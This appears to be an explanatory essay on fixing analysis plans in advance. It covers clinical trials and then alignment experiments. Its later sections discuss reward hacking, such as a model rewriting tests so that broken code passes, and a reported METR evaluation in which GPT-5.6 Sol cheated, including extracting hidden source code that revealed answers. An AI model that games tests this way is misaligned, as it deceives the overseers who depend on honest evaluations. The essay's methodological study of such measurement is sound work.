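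This didn't satisfy Congress. KFF Health News' *High-Cost Cholesterol Drug Combo Shows No Benefit Over Lower-Cost Generic Statin* quotes the committee's chairman, John Dingell, who accused the companies of an "attempt to manipulate the data". The companies replied that they had known the results for only two weeks. If so, they were still blinded when they proposed the new endpoint and when they abandoned it, and the accusation was unfair. But they had held the complete data for 19 months, they stood to lose sales, and they had selected the panel themselves. Outsiders could not confirm from a statement on a company's website that nobody had looked at the treatment code.

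### ACTT-1: a change before anyone had results

The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) began the ACTT-1 trial in February 2020 to test whether the antiviral drug remdesivir helped people in hospital with COVID-19. The planned primary outcome was each patient's condition on day 15, on a scale that ran from full activity at home to death. The team later replaced it with time to recovery within 28 days. Patients counted as recovered when they left hospital or no longer needed medical care there.

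The sequence of events is unusually easy to reconstruct. The table draws on the FDA's medical review (Chan-Tack, 2020, *Clinical Review*), the trial's preliminary report (Beigel and colleagues, 2020), and the registry dates in *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19* and The BMJ's *Remdesivir in the plague year* (2020).

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 February | The public registry lists a seven-point scale on day 15 as the primary outcome |
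| 21 February | Enrolment begins |
| 1 March | An amendment adds an eighth point to the scale and raises the target from 394 to 440 patients |
| 22 March | Trial statisticians propose time to recovery; 72 patients have enrolled |
| 2 April | The team finalises the change |
| 16 April | The registry shows the new primary outcome |
| 19 April | Enrolment ends with 1,063 patients randomised |
| 27 April | The data monitoring committee reviews results by arm |
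| 29 April | The government announces that remdesivir speeds recovery |

The change was prompted by reports from outside the trial, which suggested that COVID-19 often lasted longer than doctors had thought, so a single assessment on day 15 could miss a real benefit. Beigel and colleagues state that the statisticians who proposed the change knew neither the treatment assignments nor any outcome data. They are claiming stricter blinding than in an ordinary blinded data review, where the team has studied the pooled outcomes.

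It also mattered that no interim analysis had taken place. Suppose the monitoring committee had already compared the arms on the day-15 scale and could have stopped the trial for a good result. The two outcomes are correlated, so if remdesivir had looked better on the scale by chance, it would probably have looked better on recovery time too. An ordinary test of the new outcome would then give too many false positives, even if the reason for the switch was entirely external. In *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*, Yarahmadi, Dodd (who also co-wrote the ACTT-1 report) and colleagues (2025) calculate how much stricter the test must be. In one of their simulated trials, the difference in recovery had to exceed 2.09 standard errors rather than the usual 1.96.

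The new outcome also changed the trial's size. The team now needed 400 recoveries, which meant enrolling about 572 patients (400 / 0.7) if 70% recovered within the follow-up period. The team planned to update the 70% estimate from pooled data. Enrolment was so fast that the trial had passed 400 recoveries by the time the monitoring committee met.

Remdesivir did better than placebo on both the original outcome and the one that replaced it, so the change did not create the positive result. The final report by Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues, *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19*, gives a median recovery time of 10 days on the drug and 15 on placebo (p < 0.001). On the original day-15 scale, the odds of a better condition were 1.5 times as high on remdesivir as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 1.9).

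The announcement still caused trouble, though one sentence about the new endpoint could have prevented much of it. Critics in The BMJ pointed out that neither the government nor Gilead, the drug's maker, had mentioned the change in their statements. Outsiders found it by comparing versions of the registry entry, which they posted side by side on Twitter, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fauci's announcement of remdesivir trial findings leaves out crucial detail* (2020).

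Chan-Tack judged the change reasonable, given how little anyone knew about the disease in February, the newer evidence on its course, the early timing and the double blinding. The FDA's statistician agreed that the trial provided reliable evidence. *Statistical Review and Evaluation* (Rubin, 2021) listed the new endpoint among the complications of the analysis, but gave weight to the strong result on the original one. Keeping the old primary outcome as the key secondary outcome was an easy precaution that let readers see what the original plan would have shown.

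None of this shows that time to recovery was the best thing to measure. Some doctors thought only deaths mattered, and ACTT-1 left the effect on deaths uncertain. In the much larger SOLIDARITY trial, 11.0% of patients on remdesivir and 11.2% of those without it died in hospital, and the drug did not shorten hospital stays. Rubin thought SOLIDARITY's results did not refute ACTT-1's result on recovery, partly because SOLIDARITY was not blinded, but they did rule out a large effect on deaths.

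### The evidence an outsider can check

Rubin's review also covers two trials that Gilead ran itself, in which doctors and patients knew which treatment each patient received. He faulted both because the FDA received their statistical analysis plans only after the results were out. Gilead may well have written the plans earlier, but the agency couldn't confirm this from the date they arrived.

The missing date affects how to read the main result of one of these trials. Gilead compared two courses of remdesivir with standard care, and the p-value was 0.017 for the five-day course and 0.182 for the ten-day course. With a Bonferroni correction, the five-day result was significant because 0.017 is below the threshold of 0.025. If the plan had instead tested the courses in a fixed order, starting with ten days, the ten-day result would have failed and the five-day course would not have been tested.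 Without the date, readers can't tell whether Gilead chose its method before seeing the results, so they can't know how much weight to give the 0.017.

For ACTT-1, the public registry showed the new outcome 11 days before the monitoring committee reviewed the results. This evidence is good but incomplete, because the registry lagged two weeks behind the decision and the claim that the statisticians had seen no outcome data comes from the trial team. Small details also differ between accounts. Chan-Tack dates the amendment to 1 April, a day earlier than Beigel and colleagues, and KQED's *Remdesivir*, a reprinted STAT news report, puts enrolment on 22 March at 77 patients, not 72. These differences are too small to cast doubt on the change, but they show why a team should keep the original dated documents rather than rely on later accounts.

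The ENHANCE companies also announced their new endpoint publicly before they released any results. They had no comparable evidence of when anyone first saw the results by arm. They could have provided it by leaving the allocation code with an outside statistician who recorded every request for access, and then publishing that record with the panel's minutes.

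## Do trials keep to their plans, and does locking them change results?

The Anturane and ENHANCE trials became famous because somebody objected, so they can't show how often ordinary trials depart from their plans. To find out, reviewers have taken every trial that certain journals published over some weeks or months and compared each article with the trial's plan. They found that most teams either departed from the plan without explanation or had left important choices open in it. There is much less evidence on whether locking a complete plan and keeping to it would have changed the results.

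### Planned and published analyses in 101 trials

*Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses* (Cro, Forbes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 101 randomised trials published in six leading medical journals between January and April 2018. Two reviewers independently compared the main analysis in each article with the earliest available protocol or statistical analysis plan that described it. They checked the analysis set, the statistical model, the covariates and the handling of missing data.

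They counted two kinds of discrepancy. A "change" meant that the team used a different method from the one in the plan. An "addition" meant that the plan had left the team free to choose a method after seeing the data, because it omitted the method, described it incompletely or offered alternatives. The migraine team's first draft, with its "parametric or non-parametric methods as appropriate", would have led to an addition even if the statistician had intended all along to use the method she chose. A discrepancy counted as explained if the team had put it in a later version of the plan or disclosed it in the article, with or without a reason.

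Of the 101 trials, 89 had an available plan. Of these, 54 had at least one unexplained discrepancy, 22 had none, and 13 had articles that described the methods too poorly for the reviewers to tell. Only five of the 22 had no discrepancies at all, explained or unexplained.

| Part of the analysis | Trials with an unexplained change | Trials with an unexplained addition | Trials with either |
|---|---|---|---|
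| Analysis set | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Statistical model | 15 | 17 | 31 |
| Covariates | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| Missing data | 3 | 13 | 16 |

(One trial had both a change and an addition for the model.)

Slightly more than half of these discrepancies are additions, so vague plans are at least as common a problem as broken ones. Nearly all the discrepancies about missing data are additions. The changes are more worrying. In 12 trials the team excluded participants whom the plan would have kept, as the Anturane investigators were accused of doing, and in 11 it changed whether to adjust for covariates.

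The true number of departures is probably higher, because the reviewers could not see changes made before the earliest available plan. That plan was dated before recruitment in only 41 of the 89 trials. It was dated during recruitment in 19, typically more than a year and a half after the start, and after recruitment had ended in eight. In the other 21 it had no date. The reviewers also expected worse results from less prominent journals.

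These discrepancies don't show that the teams chose their methods to get better results, since a statistician may change a model because the planned one fails to run. It matters whether she had seen the results by arm when she changed it, but few trials reported this. Only 11 of the 101 trials stated that the statistician was blinded until the SAP was signed off, and 10 that she was blinded until database lock. Many of the others may have kept their statisticians blinded too, but readers can't tell. Of the 29 trials with an explained discrepancy, only six reported blinding until sign-off, and only two explained the discrepancy in the article itself.

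### Which trials kept closer to their plans?

Cro and colleagues found unexplained discrepancies in 22 of the 46 trials with an available SAP (48%) and in 32 of the 43 without one (74%). The safest conclusion is that trials with a SAP document their analyses better, not that writing one makes teams keep to their plans. Part of the gap comes from the counting rule, since a discrepancy counted as explained if the team had put its new method into a later SAP. Thirteen of the 46 SAPs were dated after recruitment ended, and 11 had no date. The reviewers also decided on this comparison after they had begun the study.

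Trials that published their plans early did not follow them more closely either. Of the 46 trials whose plan was public before the article, 34 had an unexplained discrepancy, compared with 20 of the 43 whose plan came out with the article. One possible reason is that publishing a plan early leaves more time for later changes, while a team that releases its plan with the article may release a version it has already revised. Cro and colleagues want journals to publish the first and last versions of both the protocol and the SAP, which would remove this difference in which version is public.

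At least one unexplained discrepancy occurred in 43 of the 61 trials without commercial funding (70%) and in 11 of the 28 with some (39%), although the article gives these percentages as 66% and 45%. A likely explanation for the difference is that companies write detailed SAPs because regulators expect them. The type of treatment may also matter, since discrepancies occurred in 25 of 47 drug trials, 10 of 12 surgical trials and all nine trials of psychological, behavioural and educational treatments. The figures measure how well a team documented its analysis, and a company could still write a biased plan and follow it exactly.

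### Have trials improved?

An older comparison found more discrepancies. *Discrepancies in sample size calculations and data analyses reported in randomised trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2008) compared protocols with published articles for 70 trials that two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2018) lists the counts from that comparison. The article differed from the protocol without acknowledgement on missing data in 39 of 49 trials, on covariate adjustment in 23 of 28, on the primary outcome analysis in 25 of 42, and on the handling of protocol deviations in 19 of 43.

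These rates run from 44% to about 80%, compared with 18% to 35% in the 2018 trials. Some of the improvement may be real, because the SPIRIT checklist for protocols first appeared in 2013. But the figures aren't directly comparable. The Danish percentages leave out many of the 70 trials, whereas Cro and colleagues based theirs on all 89. The Danish reviewers also compared only protocols and articles, so they would have missed a change properly recorded in a SAP. And the 2018 trials came from journals that mostly required authors to submit a protocol.

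A review's methods can greatly affect its findings. In *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials*, Dwan, Altman and colleagues (2014) found three studies that had compared analysis methods between documents. Their discrepancy rates ranged from 7% (3 of 42 trials) to 88% (7 of 8). None of the studies in the review tested whether selective reporting of analyses had biased the results.

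Many trial protocols were still incomplete in 2016. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the current checklist, cites two samples of protocols from that year. Almost all gave the planned number of participants, but only 57% of one sample and 78% of the other gave the outcome values the team had assumed when calculating it. Without those values, readers can't check the calculation or notice if the team later changed its assumptions.

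### Switched outcomes and the journals' replies

A team can follow its statistical model exactly and still mislead readers by reporting different outcomes from those it planned. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared the reported outcomes with those specified before each trial started. Whenever they found an undeclared difference, they sent the journal a correction letter before its deadline for letters. All five journals were listed as endorsing the CONSORT checklist, which allows teams to change outcomes if they disclose and explain the change.

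The 67 teams had planned 97 primary outcomes and correctly reported 74 of them as primary. Thirteen teams left out at least one primary outcome altogether. Of 818 planned secondary outcomes, the articles reported only 55%, and they added 365 new outcomes (5.4 per trial) without declaring them as new. Fifty-eight trials (87%) needed a correction letter.

This 87% overstates how many trials were seriously misleading, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to require a letter. The 13 trials with a missing primary outcome (19%) are a better guide to serious problems. That share is lower than in earlier work. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a 2015 review of 27 studies, found a discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcome in a median of 31% of trials. Eight of those studies gave more direct evidence of bias than a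 count of discrepancies, because they looked at the direction of the switches. The switches favoured significant results in half of the trials, and the reviewers thought the real share was higher because they often couldn't see every outcome a team had measured.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published | What the editors did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
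| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 | Replied that they had never required compliance with CONSORT |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 | Called errors in registry entries mainly a matter for the registries |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 | Left the replies to the trial teams; mean delay of 150 days |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 | Published all online, with a warning against relying on the project |
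| *The BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 | Published both online and formally corrected one trial |

The editors of *Annals* objected that plans are often imperfect and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". Plans are often imperfect, but that doesn't answer a complaint about undisclosed changes. The editors of *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* argued that articles don't have room for every planned outcome. Articles that add an average of five unplanned outcomes have room for some of the planned ones, and the rest could go in an online supplement.

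The editors' doubts about trial registries are more convincing. They considered registry entries vague and often out of date. Goldacre and colleagues used those entries only for the 38 trials that had no public pre-trial protocol, which included every *Annals* trial. If the registry entry is wrong and the protocol is private, readers can't check the outcomes at all. In April 2016, *Annals* began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it told journalists it had already planned.

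The dispute also showed that comparing outcomes is difficult even for experts. Goldacre and colleagues spent between one and seven hours on each trial. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* insisted that an article on a twelve-week trial of a hepatitis C treatment did report an outcome the letter had listed as missing, but they had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment. Goldacre and colleagues put all their coding sheets online, and outsiders found two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. They also added two outcomes to their own study after writing its protocol, and disclosed the additions.

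### Do blinded statisticians report fewer positive results?

If statisticians who know the treatment arms steer the analysis towards a significant result, their trials should report significant results more often than trials with blinded statisticians. The British project Blinding of Trial Statisticians (BOTS) tested this in *Developing guidance for a risk-proportionate approach to blinding statisticians within clinical trials* (Iflaifel, Sprange, Bell and colleagues, 2023). The researchers screened 200 publicly funded trials published between 2016 and 2020 and kept 179. For 106 of these, the published reports did not make clear whether the statistician was blinded. After writing to the trial teams, the researchers could classify 152.

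A significant primary result appeared in 23 of the 83 trials with an unblinded statistician and 19 of the 69 with a blinded one, or 28% of each group. After adjustment for other features of the trials, the odds of a significant result were almost the same (odds ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 2.13). The study therefore found no sign of bias, but it could have missed a large one. If 28% of trials with blinded statisticians report a significant result, the interval is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 16% to 45% for trials with unblinded ones.

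The BOTS study also didn't compare locked plans with unlocked ones. Some trials units sign the SAP early so that the statistician can safely see results by arm during the trial. BOTS counts such a trial as unblinded, even though the statistician fixed the main choices before seeing those results. The trials were also unlikely to show much bias, because the researchers chose a source of high-quality trials with little publication bias. Results could differ for company trials, or for small trials without an experienced statistics unit.

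Blinding of participants, clinicians and outcome assessors had a clearer association with the results. In trials that did not blind all three groups, the odds of a significant result were three times as high (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 7.78). Some treatments can't be blinded, so part of this may reflect differences between treatments. Still, it suggests that a trial with little money should blind these groups first.

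### What blinding a statistician costs

*Blinding of study statisticians in clinical trials* (Iflaifel, Partlett and colleagues, 2022), another part of BOTS, reports on six focus groups with 37 people from 19 British trials units. Participants thought blinding made a trial more credible and protected statisticians from colleagues who wanted to know how the trial was going.

Most participants still thought that an unblinded statistician could contribute more, because she can notice an odd pattern of side effects in one arm and answer the monitoring committee's questions. One statistician argued that "to do a good analysis you have to understand the context of your data". A newcomer who joins only to prepare the unblinded reports may lack that understanding. Some participants estimated that keeping the blinded and unblinded roles properly separate would take at least four statisticians per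 trial, and several complained that funders wouldn't pay for them. Others doubted that blinding could last when the blinded and unblinded statisticians shared an office.

The groups mostly agreed that statisticians rarely bias a trial knowingly, but 22 of the 37 participants were statisticians judging their own profession. The greater concern, as Gelman and Loken argued, is bias that the analyst doesn't notice.

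The project's practical result was *Guidance for achieving a risk proportionate approach to blinding statisticians* (Iflaifel, Sprange and colleagues, 2022), which recommends that each trial team weigh the benefits of blinding its statistician against the risks and costs. Like E9, it advises that a statistician who drafts or reviews the SAP stay blinded until the team has approved it. According to the guidance, keeping the statistician blinded until database lock would almost remove the risk that she biases the results, but it might weaken her oversight of the trial.

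Blinding matters more when someone has to judge which participants belong in the analysis set, or when the outcome combines data from several sources. It matters less in an open-label trial, or in a small feasibility study that only tests whether a larger trial could recruit enough people. The guidance also warns against relying on coded arms, because unequal group sizes can reveal which arm is which as easily as side effects can. The guidance may not suit trials that support an application to sell a drug, because regulators can require stricter blinding for them.

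These recommendations rest more on professional judgement than on measurements of bias. When the stakeholders rated 40 draft statements before the final meeting, more than 70% of the stakeholders agreed on only ten. But approving the SAP before unblinding is sound advice even if the BOTS estimate is exactly right, because it costs little. A second statistician is a real expense, and a trial may not need one if its outcome is simple and its analysis set includes everyone randomised.

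### Large heart trials before and after 2000

Large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute provide evidence that fixing choices in advance changes results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 of these trials, all testing drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0005).

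Teams registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, before publication, but none of the earlier ones. Registration requires a team to declare its primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared primary outcome. If those teams had been free to call that measure primary, the share of positive trials might have stayed close to its earlier level.

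Other explanations for the drop in positive results fit less well. The share of trials using placebos, which are easier to beat than existing drugs, hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after). Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have produced more positive results. Selective publication can't easily explain the drop, because the institute publishes nearly all of its large trials.

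The kind of outcome measured also changed. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list of trials, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured something like blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can improve without preventing heart attacks. Only four of the later trials did. This change doesn't explain the drop in the share of trials that found a benefit, because the drop is at least as steep among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events. Seven of 14 such trials found a benefit before 2000, and one of 21 did afterwards.

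Better medical care is a stronger alternative explanation. If patients in both arms already receive good treatment, a new drug has less room to help, and Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain some of the trend. The institute also became more directly involved in designing and running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin state that their study cannot show that registration caused the decline.

The timing of registration further weakens the causal claim. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, so many of them probably registered after they had started. Their teams may have fixed the primary outcome years earlier in a protocol, in which case registration made an existing commitment public. Registration also fixes much less than a SAP does. A team can register "death from cardiovascular disease" and still choose its covariates, analysis set and method for handling missing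 data after unblinding. Even if registration caused the whole decline, this would support declaring outcomes, and only indirectly support locking the rest of the analysis.

*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, a 2009 study of cancer drug trials, did not find the same pattern. Registered trials were as likely as unregistered ones to favour the new drug, even after adjustment for sample size, blinding and industry funding. Perhaps companies were quicker to register the trials they expected to succeed. Both studies compare trials that differed in many ways besides registration, so neither can isolate its effect.

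A more direct test would take the trials in which reviewers found an unexplained change, run the planned analysis on the original data, and compare it with the published one to see how often the change had made the treatment look better. This wouldn't work for the additions, because those teams never specified a single planned analysis.

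## Which choices in alignment experiments are made after the results are seen?

Cro and colleagues could count unexplained discrepancies because 89 of their 101 trials had a plan to compare with the article. Alignment researchers rarely publish such a plan, so readers usually can't tell which choices they made before they had results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices they could have made afterwards, in seven categories: the model, the tools and environment around it, the prompts, the experimental design, the processing of responses, the analysis and the reporting.

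Vaccaro argues that low cost makes the problem worse in experiments on how AI models behave than in psychology. A psychologist who wants to try another version of an experiment has to recruit and pay more people. With an AI model, another version takes seconds and costs pennies, and the paper often doesn't mention the abandoned versions. Testing a model on a standard benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring) is also cheap, but it leaves researchers far fewer choices than a behavior experiment does. The argument is plausible, though a list of possible choices can't show how often researchers make them after seeing the results. Experiments that involve training a model also cost more, which limits how many versions a team can try.

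### A hypothetical study of reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. Suppose a team develops a training method to reduce reward hacking, then tests the baseline and the trained model on the same 500 tasks. The method has no effect, so both models have a true reward hacking rate of 20%, and any improvement the team reports is false.

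| Choice | What the team could decide late | Clinical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | Which model to train, and which saved version of it to test | Which patients to recruit, and in which week to measure the outcome |
| Prompts | How to word the tasks and instructions | The instructions to patients and the wording of the diary |
| Hyperparameters | The settings of the training run | The dose of the new drug |
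| Tuning of the baseline | How many settings to try for the comparison model | The dose of the comparison drug |
| Metric | What counts as reward hacking | The primary outcome |
| Judge model | Which AI model marks the answers | The person who assesses the outcome |
| Number of runs | When to stop training and testing more copies | The sample size and the stopping rule |
| Filtering | What to do with refusals, unreadable answers and failed runs | The analysis set and the handling of missing data |

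Vaccaro's list covers most of these choices but omits training hyperparameters and the effort spent on the baseline, probably because she is mainly interested in how finished models behave.

### Which model, and which prompt?

The team might test five candidate models and train the one that hacks most often, since it has the most room to improve. If all five have a true rate of 20%, the highest measured rate will average about 22.1%, because chance makes some models look worse than they are. Unless the team measures the chosen model again before training it, even useless training will seem to remove about two percentage points. The migraine trial has a similar problem, because people tend to join when their headaches are unusually bad. But its placebo arm improves for the same reason, so the comparison between the arms stays fair.

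During training, researchers usually save several versions of the model, called checkpoints. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest rate is like reporting whichever week of the migraine trial shows the largest difference between the arms.

The prompt, which is the text the model receives, also affects the result. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, believes that the prompts in its test set-up and the wording of its tasks can influence how often a model cheats. Even if both models in the hypothetical study receive the same prompt, the team can try several wordings and keep the one that produces the largest gap between them.

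Vaccaro ran an experiment to see how far such choices can move a result. She tested AI models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen (the anchor). She crossed nine models from three families with three system prompts (general instructions that come before the question), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 specifications. On her index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

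With results like these, a researcher could report that AI models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they do the reverse. She could also pick three models from different families that happen to agree and present them as a robustness check.

The range probably overstates how much a careful researcher could change the result. Each specification uses only one of the five questions, and averaging over all five would leave 486 specifications with less noise in each. Some of the differences between models may also be real findings. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and takes no position on whether AI models anchor.

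### The best of ten settings

Hyperparameters are training settings that researchers choose, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Suppose the team tries ten settings, scores each trained model on the 500 test tasks, and reports only the best result.

If a model hacks 20% of the time, its measured rate on 500 tasks has a standard error of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 500) ≈ 0.0179, or 1.79 percentage points.

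The lowest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors below the mean. The expected rate for the best setting is therefore 20 − 1.54 × 1.79 ≈ 17.2%, an apparent gain of 2.8 points from a method that does nothing. If the team compares this setting with one measurement of the baseline and ignores the other nine settings, the gain will be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level about 25% of the time. This is lower than the 40% for ten independent tests because all ten comparisons share one baseline. Each further setting adds less to the expected gain, which would reach 4.5 points with a hundred settings.

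The calculation assumes the ten errors are independent. But all ten models attempt the same 500 tasks, and their scores will be more alike if some tasks lead every model to hack and others lead none to. If every model always hacked the same 100 tasks, all ten would score exactly 20%, and choosing among them would not change the reported score.

The simplest remedy is to choose the setting on one set of tasks and score it on another. On 500 new tasks, the chosen model's expected rate is 20% again, because its luck on the old tasks doesn't carry over.

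In many studies the baseline is a rival training method with its own hyperparameters. If the team tries ten settings for its own method and one for the rival, its own method gets an expected advantage of 2.8 points. Trying ten for each cancels the bias in the difference, although both measured rates will still be too low. Unequal tuning can also produce a real difference that is wrongly attributed to the methods themselves, as when a company tests the best dose of its own drug against too low a dose of a competitor's.

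Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite five earlier papers for the claim that reported gains in machine learning often come from changes to hyperparameters rather than from the proposed idea. They regard searching hyperparameters for a desired result as a form of p-hacking. They would like researchers to report results for all reasonable settings, which is more informative than reporting only the best one but takes a lot of compute when each setting needs its own training run.

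### The metric and the judge

The team also has to define reward hacking. It could count every attempt to game the score or only the successful ones, and it could weight serious cases more heavily. If it looks at five metrics and reports the best, its risk of a false positive can reach 23%, as with the five outcomes of the migraine trial.

Researchers often use another AI model, called a judge, to decide whether each of the 1,000 answers contains a hack. The judge's mistakes are most harmful when they differ between the conditions. Suppose it catches 90% of the baseline's hacks but only 75% of the trained model's, because training has made that model describe its work more smoothly. If the true rate is 20% in both conditions, the measured rates are 18% and 15%. More test tasks wouldn't remove this error, because it isn't random. If the team tries several judges and keeps the one that gives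 the clearest result, it may well choose the judge most easily misled by smooth descriptions.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices change a conclusion. They collected 37 social science tasks in which researchers label texts, such as marking sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. They formed 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They tested each hypothesis first on reference labels, mostly from people, and then on labels from 18 AI models, with five to seven prompts per task.

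About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best AI models, and about half were wrong with the smallest. A conclusion counted as wrong if the AI labels produced a significant difference where the reference labels did not, missed one that the reference labels showed, or reversed its direction. A researcher free to choose among all the models and prompts could find a significant difference in 94.4% of the cases where the reference labels showed none, and could reverse the direction of the difference in 68.3% of the cases where they showed one. Choosing among only the seven best models still allowed a false positive in 69.7% of cases.

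On one task, even labels that scored 96% on a common measure of accuracy led to wrong conclusions in 16% of cases. Wrong conclusions were most common when the reference labels gave a p-value close to 0.05, where the false-positive rate approached 70%.

Some of these errors arise because Baumann and colleagues treated a non-significant difference in the reference labels as no difference, when it could be a real one that the sample was too small to detect. Two imperfect measurements of a borderline effect will often give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are well behind today's, and a current AI judge would probably make fewer mistakes. But a team could still try several judges and keep the one whose results it preferred.

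Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using a small number of human labels as a safeguard. When they analysed only 100 human labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and AI labels without a correction. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

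### Another training run

Training a model uses random numbers, for example to order the examples, so two runs with identical settings but different random seeds produce slightly different models. If a team trains three copies, finds nothing significant and trains three more, it is using the kind of flexible stopping rule that raised the false-positive rate to 7.7% in Simmons and colleagues' simulations. The team could also train ten copies and report only the best.

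New test tasks don't fully correct for picking the best copy. Suppose the true hacking rates of separately trained copies vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 2 points. Measured on 500 tasks, the rates have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.79²) ≈ 2.7 points, so the best of ten copies looks about 4.1 points better than average. On new tasks its advantage shrinks only to about 2.3 points, because the chosen copy really does hack less. That copy may be worth using, but its advantage isn't evidence for the training method, because the next copy trained the same way will hack at a rate of 20% on average. To test the method, the team needs new training runs as well as new tasks.

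### Refusals, failed runs and cheating

Some answers don't get a clear score because the model refuses the task, the scoring program can't read the output, or the run crashes. The corresponding cases in a trial are participants who drop out or lose their diaries.

Suppose the baseline hacks 100 of the 500 tasks and does the other 400 honestly, while the trained model hacks 80, does 370 honestly and refuses 50. If the team counts refusals as tasks without a hack, the trained model's hack rate is 80/500 = 16%. If it excludes refusals, the rate is 80/450 = 17.8%. If it counts every task not done honestly as a failure, the trained model fails on 130/500 = 26% of tasks and the baseline on 20%, so by this measure training made things worse. All three rules are defensible, and a team that has already seen the results knows which one favours its method.

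In June 2026, a rule of this kind determined the main figure in one of METR's evaluations. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model would complete half the time. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

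| How METR scored cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the first figure roughly level with that of the older Claude Opus 4.6, and the last is nearly seven working weeks. Depending on the scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol looks like either an ordinary advanced model or one far ahead of the rest.

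The 11.3-hour figure follows METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure, so METR didn't choose it to suit this model. METR published all three figures and considers none of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs wasn't a neutral choice, because it removed all the data on several especially informative long tasks. Counting those runs as failures makes more sense if the question is what the model can do within the rules, much as the composite strategy in clinical trials counts patients who stop taking a drug as treatment failures.

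Even with a standard rule, some decisions are made after the runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff and automated searches flag suspicious runs once the results are in. Several people then review those runs and decide the scores before the final analysis, which makes it harder to choose scores that produce a particular time horizon. METR also chooses each model's tools using a small separate set of tasks, so it doesn't tune them on the tasks used to measure the time horizon.

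### The curve behind a time horizon

METR calculates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, which had penalised steep curves. This lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

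In a note later that month, METR (2026) tried other reasonable ways to do the analysis, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon of any model it had measured by then.

| Analysis | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard analysis after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| With an adjustment for errors in the human task times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| With only the tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
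| With both changes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Other curve shapes lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 35%. Better performance can also lower the estimate. In the note, altering the data to show Opus 4.6 solving every task shorter than 15 minutes reduced its time horizon from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it stays above 50% for longer tasks.

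Most of these alternatives give lower figures than METR's headline estimate, but generally within its confidence interval, which often runs from about half the estimate to double. The author considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. Evidence on long tasks is especially limited. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In a post for METR (2026) the same month, one of the method's main authors warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

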